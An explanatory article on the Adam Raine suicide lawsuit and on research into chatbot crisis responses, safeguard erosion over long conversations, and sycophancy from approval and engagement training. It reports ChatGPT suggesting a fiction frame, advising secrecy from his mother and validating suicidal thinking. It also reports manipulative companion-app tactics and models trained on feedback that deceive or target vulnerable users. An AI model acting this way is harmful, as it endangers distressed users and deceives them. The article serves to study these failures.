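OpenAI cites the suicidal thoughts that Adam reported having in the years before he used ChatGPT, and a medicine he was taking that could worsen such thoughts. In its filing, OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals to "crisis resources and trusted individuals". If all of them came after his first mention of suicide in December, they averaged nearly one a day. In his last weeks and days, Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored.

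OpenAI adds that Raine ignored its warnings and broke its rules. Gizmodo lists three of those rules, which required a parent's permission, prohibited use for suicide or self-harm, and prohibited bypassing safety measures. OpenAI also cites a help page that warned users not to rely on the chatbot's output without checking it.

OpenAI has a serious argument. Raine was a teenager with a long history of suicidal thoughts, and the family's own filing quotes him tracing them back to about age 11. He was taking a medicine that may have increased his risk. ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to turn to other people, and when it resisted his requests, he gave it a false reason for them. A company cannot make a user follow good advice, and a chatbot that disbelieved everyone who claimed to be writing fiction would fail many honest writers.

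The referral count is less informative than it looks. *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own* (Mukesh, 2025) reports that a Washington Post analysis found 74 warnings against suicide. The Post used data supplied by the family's lawyers, according to a passage quoted by Currier (2025). The two figures may count different things, because advice to talk to a friend is a referral to a trusted person but not necessarily a warning. Neither figure shows what followed the referrals or warnings. A referral does much less good when it is followed by the information Raine had asked for, or by advice to keep something from his mother, than when it leads to a phone call.

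Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but they do not show that the conversations had no effect on that danger. Once he had disclosed those thoughts, they were also a reason for more caution. The rule about parental permission raises a similar problem. The family alleges that the chatbot's memory had recorded his age as 16, so ChatGPT may have kept answering him despite having a record that he was young enough to need permission.

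### The family's reply

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's filing "disturbing" and accused the company of trying to "find fault in everyone else", Carrier Management reports. His central argument is that Adam used ChatGPT as OpenAI had built it to be used, by confiding in it and continuing to talk. It was designed to remember him, respond warmly and keep a conversation going, and the family's amended filing alleges that OpenAI had instructed it not to end conversations about suicide.

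The argument is strongest where ChatGPT went beyond Adam's requests, as when it suggested the fiction frame and offered help with the letter. It is weaker where he gave a false reason after a referral. The family's own excerpts contradict another of their lawyers, J. Eli Wade-Scott, who told Tuquero that the chatbot "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". In some excerpts, ChatGPT told Adam to value his hesitation, warned him that he was in medical danger or resisted a request. The evidence fits an inconsistent product better than one that always agreed. Inconsistency can also be dangerous, because sensible advice gives a user more reason to trust what the chatbot says later.

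### What the full transcripts could settle

The sealed transcripts could show whether Adam had presented his requests as fiction before ChatGPT suggested it, how often he disguised his purpose, and whether ordinary questions got the same answers. They could also show when ChatGPT made each referral and what followed. They would contain the message that led to the advice about his mother, any other messages in which the chatbot encouraged him to tell his family, and the rest of the December reply.

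The transcripts would leave other disputes unresolved. Adam wrote that people had ignored his cries for help, but the transcripts cannot confirm that anyone heard them. They also cannot separate the effect of the conversations from the effects of the medicine or of events at home and school. OpenAI's internal logs would be better evidence of what its systems flagged at the time and whether any employee knew. Finding out whether ChatGPT would have answered another distressed teenager the same way would require tests and other users' conversations. Even a complete record of what Adam wrote and read could not establish whether he would have lived if the chatbot had answered him differently.

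## How chatbots respond when a distressed user presses on

Researchers use invented users to compare how chatbots respond to distress, since nobody can replay a real person's conversations, such as Adam Raine's, with a different chatbot. They write the invented user's messages in advance, or have a second model write them during the conversation, then send them to several chatbots and compare the replies. Many studies have used single-turn tests, which send one message and score one reply. Multi-turn tests, which run over many messages, reveal more about what happens when a user keeps going.

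### Why safeguards weaken over a long conversation

A long, hopeless conversation can outweigh a model's trained caution. Developers' use of mostly short examples in safety training makes this worse. A message about suicide that comes after three hundred others, unlike one that opens a conversation, doesn't resemble those examples.

The chatbot's replies also stay in the input and set a precedent for later ones. Once the chatbot has given in, the model is continuing a conversation in which the assistant gives in. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, suggest that even a partial refusal can have this effect, because the model may build on what it conceded instead of refusing again.

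Even a small lapse rate can make an unsafe reply likely over many replies. Suppose a chatbot replies safely 99.5% of the time and each reply is independent of the others. The chance of at least one lapse in 300 replies is then 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. With 99.9% reliability, it would still be 26%. To keep it below 1%, the chatbot could lapse only about once in 30,000 replies. Three hundred is not an extreme number, since Raine's family says he was having more than 300 chats a day by the end.

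Lapses tend to cluster because each one becomes part of the input for the next reply. If a chatbot lapses in a tenth of its replies in one conversation out of 20, and never in the other 19, its average reliability is 99.5%, but only about 5% of 300-reply conversations contain a lapse. Each of those contains about 30. The same average can therefore describe a small risk to nearly every heavy user or a grave risk to a few.

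The 78% could also be too low if the 99.5% comes from tests of short conversations and reliability falls as a conversation grows. The calculation is a reason to distrust a high percentage per reply, but it can't predict what will happen to any particular user.

Salmani and Lewis measured how often models reply safely as a user keeps pursuing a harmful request. They tested three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from OpenAI, Meta and Google with two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, and a separate classifier marked every reply as safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of 51st replies. Most of the fall had happened by the sixth reply, so a safeguard can weaken within minutes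 as well as over months.

The classifier also scored the simulated user's messages, which tended to become milder as the conversation went on, while the replies kept getting less safe. This suggests the models were responding to the accumulated history and not only to the latest message, although a mildly worded message can still serve a harmful aim. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of length and repetition. Neither request concerned self-harm.

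*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kalinich and colleagues inserted suicidal statements into real therapy transcripts after 0 to 200 turns. The later the statement came, the less reliably the models flagged it. Presenting a request as fiction or academic work can also weaken refusals. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that fiction had this effect in Raine's case.

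### OpenAI's admission and its later tests

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" over a long exchange. In its example, the chatbot gives a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. The company also said its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked.

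According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the Raines' lawyers say in their complaint that GPT-4o, the older model Raine had used, scored 100% on single-prompt self-harm tests but 73.5% on multi-turn ones. They cite the system card for GPT-5, the safety report OpenAI published with that model in August 2025. They also allege, as Tech Policy Press reports, that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts.

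If the complaint reports the figures correctly, GPT-4o went from a perfect score to failing about a quarter of the time when the test ran over several messages. Length may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI builds some of its later benchmarks from prompts chosen to be difficult, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If the multi-turn conversations were also harder cases, GPT-4o would have scored lower on them at any length. But the family's point about testing doesn't depend on the cause, because a company that relied on the perfect score would have missed the failures.

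OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o and changed its tests. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. That is a large improvement if OpenAI measured the share of whole conversations without a lapse. If it measured the share of safe replies instead, and the replies are independent, then at 95% a lapse is more likely than not by the 14th reply.

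OpenAI's scores for later versions rose unevenly. The GPT-5.1 system card compared the model's faster version with its August 2025 equivalent. Scores rose from 0.858 to 0.950 on requests for self-harm instructions, but only from 0.893 to 0.909 on expressions of suicidal or self-harming intent. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which simulated users hold extended conversations about self-harm. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced an update meant to detect risk that emerges gradually.

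### What happens after a user declines help

Safety tests most often look for a crisis referral, but many people in a crisis refuse help at first. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond to that refusal, using 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies.

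Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians on the team had adapted from a standard suicide risk scale. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five expressed active thoughts of suicide and five expressed intent. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a friend, the user declined, up to ten times. After the tenth refusal, or as soon as a reply contained no referral, the user changed the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history.

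The main measure was persistence, the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. A separate model, from a company whose chatbots were not in the study, checked each reply for a referral during the conversation.

All 2,550 conversations included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply, so every chatbot would have scored nearly full marks on a single-turn test. The chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Average persistence ranged from 0.01 refusals for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Across all chatbots, 27.4% of conversations still included a referral after the tenth refusal.

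Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent chatbot in repeating its referral, but it was not obviously the most helpful, since it asked about the user's safety in only 2.0% of its replies to refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in all of its replies to refusals but hardly ever recommended anyone else. Neither did much to find out why the user had refused. Across all 17 chatbots, 8,818 replies urged users to get outside help, but the chatbots asked what was stopping them in only 173 of those replies (2.0%). A chatbot that doesn't ask can't tell a user who fears a forced hospital stay from one who can't afford treatment, and the two need different answers.

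The table lists seven of the chatbots, from most to least persistent, and shows how differently they combined these behaviours. The first two columns of figures are percentages of conversations, and the last two are percentages of replies during the refusals.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the subject changed | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers to help |
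|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 99.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3 | 82.0 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 89.3 | 97.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7 | 54.7 | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0 | 34.0 | 98.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 79.9 | 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The persistence score doesn't distinguish a chatbot that left out the crisis line once to ask what was happening from one that had stopped giving it for good, because the script moved on at the first reply without a referral. The second column of figures helps to separate the two. Claude Opus 5.5 returned to the referral in 76.0% of its conversations after the user changed the subject, which suggests that it had often left it out only temporarily. GLM 5.3 returned to it in only 8.0%. The audit can't show what either would have done if the user had kept talking about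 suicide.

The chatbots responded to how serious the disclosure was, but mostly later in the conversation. They sustained 1.26 more refusals on average after a statement of intent than after a passive wish to be dead. Once the subject changed, they returned to the referral in 68.4% of the conversations that opened with intent, compared with 40.0% of those that opened with a passive wish. Persistence depended much more on the chatbot than on what the user disclosed.

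Nepal and colleagues also compared five chatbots with their immediate predecessors, and in all five cases the newer version persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two pairs, while both Claude pairs were already close to zero and Google's pair stayed close to ten. The evidence that new releases are getting substantially worse on this measure therefore comes only from OpenAI. The data don't show why persistence fell, but developers may have been trying to make referrals less mechanical, since some researchers argue that chatbots insert crisis resources where they don't belong.

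Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80). ChatGPT did something similar when it asked Raine to let their conversation be the first place where someone saw him. Gatekeeper training teaches the opposite, connecting the person with someone else. However, the audit's measure of this language was its least reliable. One model coded the replies, and when three others recoded a sample of 200, they found such language in 14.5% to 28.0% of replies, compared with the first model's 35.0%. One of the three also ranked the chatbots quite differently. The pattern is plausible, but its strength is uncertain.

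The study has other limits. The scripted user had no age or history and refused in the same words each time, while real people explain themselves, soften and change their minds. The researchers used the models through a programming interface, without the standing instructions, filters and memory that a consumer app may add. The conversations averaged about 16 replies, far fewer than in the cases that went to court.

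The largest gap is that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to defend, but repeating the same referral ten times may only convince a user that the chatbot isn't listening. Nepal and colleagues note that no one has tested which kind of continued engagement makes people more likely to accept help. Until someone does, the audit can show that chatbots differ, but not which does the most good.

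### When the user only hints at distress

Some distressed users never press the subject. They ask for help with dinner or a message to a friend and mention in passing that they aren't sleeping and have stopped seeing people. Peart and colleagues tested six models on such conversations in June and July 2026. Three community mental health support workers helped them design nine scenarios covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity. Each scenario had five warning signs, which the team meant to be worrying together but not a crisis individually.

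The user sent the same 21 everyday messages in every conversation. In one version, all five warning signs came in the last message. In the other, they came one at a time, every fifth message. Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable final reply for each scenario, which ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the everyday task aside and dealing with the user's safety first.

All six models did worse when the signs were spread out. GPT-5.5 met the standard in 59% of conversations when the signs came together and 3% when they didn't. Grok 4.3 fell from 41% to 3%, DeepSeek V4 from 39% to 6% and Llama 4 Maverick from 26% to 4%. The two Claude models fell less, Opus 5 from 97% to 87% and Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%. The support workers hardly changed their expectations, and there was only one scenario where either of them accepted a weaker reply because the signs were spread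 out.

The strict standard makes the lowest scores look worse than they are. GPT-5.5 still suggested some support in 71% of the conversations with scattered signs, though usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. The team scored the replies with a Claude model, which could have favoured the two Claude models in the test. One researcher checked a sample of 80 replies without knowing how the user had presented the warning signs, and agreed closely with the scoring. None of the signs was an explicit statement of suicidal intent, so the study tested whether chatbots detect risk, not whether they resist a request.

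These results matter for the user-provocation defence because the user in this study only mentioned the problems gradually, as people often do, and wasn't pushing for anything. A safeguard that works only when someone describes all their symptoms in one message will miss many of the people it is meant to protect.

### Companion apps

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and four general-purpose chatbots through the interfaces that ordinary users see. Neither of the two studies above included Character.AI. The three Character.AI characters tested were a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader". A separate model played six users from Singapore, ranging from a teenager to an elderly widow. Each user appeared at two stages, thinking about suicide and planning it.

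The result was 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, GPT-5.4, flagged harmful behaviour in the replies, such as endorsing a hopeless belief, drawing the user away from other people or helping to advance a plan. The companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose chatbots.

The general-purpose chatbots varied widely around that average. Grok 4.3 drew five or more flags in 82.5% of its conversations, compared with 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok's share was similar to those of the companion apps, which ranged from 76.7% for Replika to 92.5% for the Character.AI therapist. All three Character.AI characters ran on the same model and scored between 85.0% and 92.5%. On this measure, a character's personality seems to have mattered less than the underlying product, and calling a character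 a therapist did not make it safer.

The companion apps did worst when the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. Replika's average rose from 6.0 flags to 18.0, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. In 70.8% of the planning conversations, the companion apps glorified or normalised suicide, moved the user closer to acting or supplied harmful information. Liao and colleagues warn that the scoring model may have been more sensitive to explicit content, but this wouldn't explain why GPT-5.5's count fell.

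Chatbots sometimes recognised a crisis but still replied unsafely. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85.0% of its conversations, yet had one of the worst safety records. The companion apps often responded without judgement but seldom referred users to crisis help.

The flag counts deserve some caution. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but their agreement on the definitions doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. One reply could also receive several flags. The ranking of the products is more reliable than the exact counts because the differences between products are so large.

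A chatbot can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. GPT-5.5 was among the safest when the simulated user was openly suicidal, but it almost never met the support workers' standard when the signs of distress were scattered. Claude Sonnet 5 had the fewest harmful replies in Liao and colleagues' evaluation but was among the first to stop recommending outside help in Nepal and colleagues' audit. Grok 4.7 was among the last to stop recommending it, although the earlier Grok 4.3 was flagged nearly as often as the companion apps. Repeating a helpline number and avoiding harmful replies are separate abilities, so a company could truthfully advertise whichever its product does better.

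### Conversations with real users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied real rather than simulated conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported, or whose relatives had reported, psychological harm caused by a chatbot. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. A model labelled the messages, and two researchers checked by hand every message it had marked as suicidal, confirming 69.

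The chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of these 69 cases. It discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. A reply could do more than one of these things, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

These figures can't show how often chatbots encourage self-harm among users in general. The researchers looked for people whom chatbots had harmed, and all 19 showed signs of delusional thinking. A few people may also have written most of the suicidal messages. A model labeled the chatbots' replies, and it agreed only moderately well with human readers.

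The logs show that chatbots gave harmful replies in real use, to people who were not following a researcher's script. They also allow a rough comparison with the scripted tests. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots recommended help in 99.7% of their first replies to a suicidal statement, while the chatbots in these logs discouraged self-harm or offered a referral little more than half the time. Part of the gap may come from the length of the real conversations, but GPT-4o was also an older model and these users were unusual. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

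### The same user with different chatbots

Researchers can't tell from real logs how much of a reply was due to the user, because each user talks to a chatbot differently. Peart and colleagues removed that difference by using a fixed script, so every model received the same messages in the same order. Claude Opus 5 met the support workers' standard in 87% of conversations with scattered signs, while GPT-5.5 met it in 3%. Differences between users can't explain that gap, and chance is unlikely to, since the researchers ran each conversation at least 30 times. That leaves the model or, when researchers test a finished app, the product built around it.

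The inference holds almost as well for Nepal and colleagues' audit. Their script branched, so a persistent chatbot faced more refusals than one that gave up early. But all 17 chatbots faced the same first refusal, and only some stopped recommending help at that point. The inference is weaker for the companion apps, because Liao and colleagues' simulated user reacted to what the chatbot wrote. An encouraging reply could have made the user more desperate, which could have led to a worse reply. Some of the difference between two products may therefore reflect how their conversations had already diverged.

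This reasoning explains only the differences between chatbots. If they all failed in the same way, comparing them wouldn't show whether the cause was a shared flaw or something about the user's messages. A test with a scripted user also can't show what a real person contributed to a particular conversation. Raine, for example, gave ChatGPT a false reason for some of his questions, which the scripted users never did.

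After ten refusals, GPT-5.6 Luna still recommended outside help in 66.0% of its conversations, while its successor, GPT-6 Luna, did so in 20.7% with the same script. The change came from something OpenAI did between the two releases, intentionally or not.

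## How training on user approval leads a chatbot to validate suicidal thinking

Developers can unintentionally change a chatbot's answers to suicidal users by rewarding replies that people like. People tend to like agreement, and a chatbot that has become more agreeable about essays and business plans may also agree with a suicidal user that nothing will ever get better. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI deliberately heightened GPT-4o's sycophancy to make users depend on it.

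Experiments provide good evidence that rewarding approval can make a model more agreeable. The evidence that a wish for engagement made ChatGPT validate suicidal thinking is much weaker, and the records that could confirm this claim are not public.

### How ratings become a reward

A reward model is a separate model that predicts raters' choices by giving each reply a score. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split. If 60% of raters prefer A, its score should be about 0.4 higher than B's.

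The reward model learns which replies raters chose, but not why. One rater may pick a reply because it is kinder and another because it agrees with the user, and the data look the same. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

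The developer then adjusts the chatbot to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the standard objective. Training looks for the model π that maximises:

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

In this formula, x is the conversation so far, y is a reply, and r(x, y) is its score. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the model's replies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_base. Subtracting it discourages the chatbot from producing strange text that happens to score well. A larger β shrinks this penalty, so training favors high scores more strongly.

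The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a validating reply or a candid one, and 60% of raters prefer the validating reply. With β at 1, the trained model gives the validating reply 60% of the time. With β at 5, it does so 88% of the time, so training has amplified the raters' mild preference.

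The result also depends on the starting model. This kind of training changes how often a model gives replies it could already produce, so it has little effect if the model was almost certain to give the candid reply. Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy rises when agreeing replies are over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring replies. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this predicted how the model's behaviour changed. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief. A person's hopeless prediction about their future is harder to mark as false, so raters may find it harder to penalise a reply that agrees with it.

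### Care and approval in one score

Companies combine several signals in the reward. Suppose a developer scores each reply on care (how well it serves the user) and approval (how much the user likes it), and calculates the reward as care + w × approval. A user writes that they are exhausted and that nothing will ever change. A candid reply, which questions that prediction and suggests involving someone else, scores 0.8 on care and 0.4 on approval. A validating reply, which agrees with the prediction, scores 0.5 on care and 0.9 on approval.

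The candid reply scores 0.8 + 0.4w and the validating reply scores 0.5 + 0.9w, so they tie when the weight w is 0.6. At 0.5 the candid reply scores higher, 1.00 to 0.95, and at 0.7 the validating reply does, 1.13 to 1.08. A developer who raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 to make the chatbot more pleasant would also have made validation the higher-scoring reply to a despairing user, perhaps without looking at any conversations about suicide.

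A reply can be kind and candid at once. In this invented example, a third reply that acknowledged the exhaustion before questioning the prediction might score 0.8 on both, and would then beat the validating reply at any weight below 3.

Clinicians recommend something like this third reply. Telling someone that their pain is real and understandable is very different from telling them that death is a reasonable response to it. Moore and colleagues note that acknowledging and discussing suicidal thoughts can help patients, while indulging fantasies about suicide may not help and could make things worse. ChatGPT did both with Adam Raine, and a developer can't tell from a thumbs-up which of the two a user liked.

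The timing of feedback adds to the problem because people usually rate a reply soon after reading it, while its effect on their safety may appear only days later. A rating given during an hour or two of severe suicidal desire reflects what the person liked in that state, and they have little reason to change it once they feel differently.

### Where engagement can enter

Engagement, or how much people use a product, is different from approval, which is what they say about a reply. Some companies have openly trained chatbots on engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion app, built a reward model from signs that users were engaged. In one version, a reply counted as a success if the user wrote back, so a reply that persuaded a lonely user to log off and phone a friend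 counted as a failure. The chatbot drafted several replies each time, and the software sent the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%.

Developers still train chatbots on user approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a character chatbot whose reward comes mainly from a preference model. The reward also includes predictions from models trained on real users' behaviour, which serve as a proxy for engagement.

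OpenAI denies that it measures ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. These statements can both be true, but a student who found the help useful and a lonely person who has come to depend on it both count as returning users.

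For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the rate at which users returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure by April 2025. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which they also describe, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, but the result is a reason not to treat frequent use as proof of benefit. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

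A target like that can influence which model a company releases, though it doesn't train the model. A company that builds several versions and releases the one with the highest return rate is optimising for engagement, even if it never rewarded individual replies for engagement. This optimisation is weaker than in Chai's system, because the company chooses among a handful of models rather than scoring millions of replies.

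### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the worked example, with the weight on approval crossing a threshold that nobody had measured. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and said changes to memory and the use of fresher data might also have contributed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

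The tests before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those users were also more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it put the trial results ahead of its testers' doubts. It did test answers about suicide, but the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so they could easily miss a chatbot that agreed too readily with a sad user.

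OpenAI's account is good evidence that training on user approval contributed to the sycophancy, since a company has little reason to invent such a fault. However, OpenAI published no figures on how the updated model responded to suicidal users.

The update also can't explain what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine, who died two weeks before the update was released. OpenAI later went back to a version from late March, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries include that version among those Altman called too sycophantic. It could have affected only about the last two weeks of Raine's conversations, and his family says that ChatGPT was giving him information about suicide methods from January. If user approval shaped those replies, it did so through earlier training, about which OpenAI has published much less.

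### Experiments with approval

Experiments with people support the idea that users reward agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told writers they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

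They then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more balanced one. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on those ratings, or chose between the two chatbots by how many users came back, would favour the one that gave worse advice. However, Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts, and a suicidal person may respond differently to agreement, especially if they were hoping that someone would object.

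*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which even an ideally rational user can become confident of a false belief by talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The model concerns delusions, but someone who believes that their family would be better off without them could become more confident of that belief in a similar way if a chatbot kept finding reasons to agree.

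*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on user feedback changes a model. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it a good rating if it encouraged them. The model gave sound advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them.

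The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. People in a suicidal crisis are also a small minority of a chatbot's users, so a company that looked only at average results could miss harm to them. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy.

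Adding ordinary safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in a travel-booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of the trip instead.

Language models, rather than real people, played the users in this experiment. The researchers had the models write the susceptible users as gullible or over-dependent, but the effect persisted without that label. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce a model that treats vulnerable users differently, but it is not evidence that any company has released one.

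### Goodbyes and affirming stories

Companion apps give some evidence of how products built for engagement behave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had a model chat briefly with six apps, say goodbye and record the response, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of responses on average used guilt, neediness, teasing hints or similar tactics to keep the user from leaving. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of these tactics.

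De Freitas and colleagues audited what the apps wrote, not how the companies had trained them. Of the five apps, Chai had the lowest rate of these replies, at 13.5%, and PolyBuzz had the highest, at 59.0%. Yet Chai's maker had published a method for training on engagement two years earlier. Chai may have changed its system since 2023, but the ranking is not what one would expect if engagement rewards alone produced the replies. Also, many characters on these apps are fictional, and some would try to keep a user from leaving because their role calls for it.

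The tactics keep people talking. In a controlled experiment with 1,161 adults, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average after a polite farewell, compared with 98 seconds when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. Curiosity helped explain the extra time, but enjoyment did not. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, but not why they stayed longer. In another experiment, such messages made people more inclined to stop using the app. Training on session length could therefore encourage a tactic that training on return rates would discourage.

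In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) looked for signs of engagement training in transcripts of long chatbot conversations, including some with people who later died by suicide. They describe "affirmative narration", in which a chatbot draws the user into a familiar story, such as that of a misunderstood young person with one loyal friend, and then affirms whatever the user adds. Unlike an improvising actor, who accepts what a partner offers but develops the scene through tension, the chatbot offers no resistance.

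This is a good description of some of the replies Raine received, including the one that presented ChatGPT as the friend who had seen everything. But Roine and colleagues also claim that training to maximise engagement taught chatbots to tell such stories. Close reading can't establish that, because several kinds of training could have produced the same transcript.

The chat logs of people harmed by chatbots have a similar limit. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but their count included summaries of what the user had said, which good listeners also give. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Such messages may keep people talking, or people already deeply involved may be more likely to exchange them.

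### Other explanations

Raters' preference for gentle replies over blunt ones may be enough to produce some of this behaviour, even when the raters are not trying to keep anyone on an app. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested the effect of warmth without training on user approval. They rewrote the chatbot's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same, and trained five models on them. On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The warm models were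 also more likely to agree with false beliefs. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals or better, so warmth seems to have caused the extra errors.

The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as before. This suggests that warmth could better explain why a chatbot agrees with hopeless beliefs than why it answers questions about methods, as Raine's family describes.

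A chatbot may also learn to agree with users by imitating human writing, which includes countless conversations in which friends agree with each other. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used three tests to trace sycophancy through the training of three open models. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

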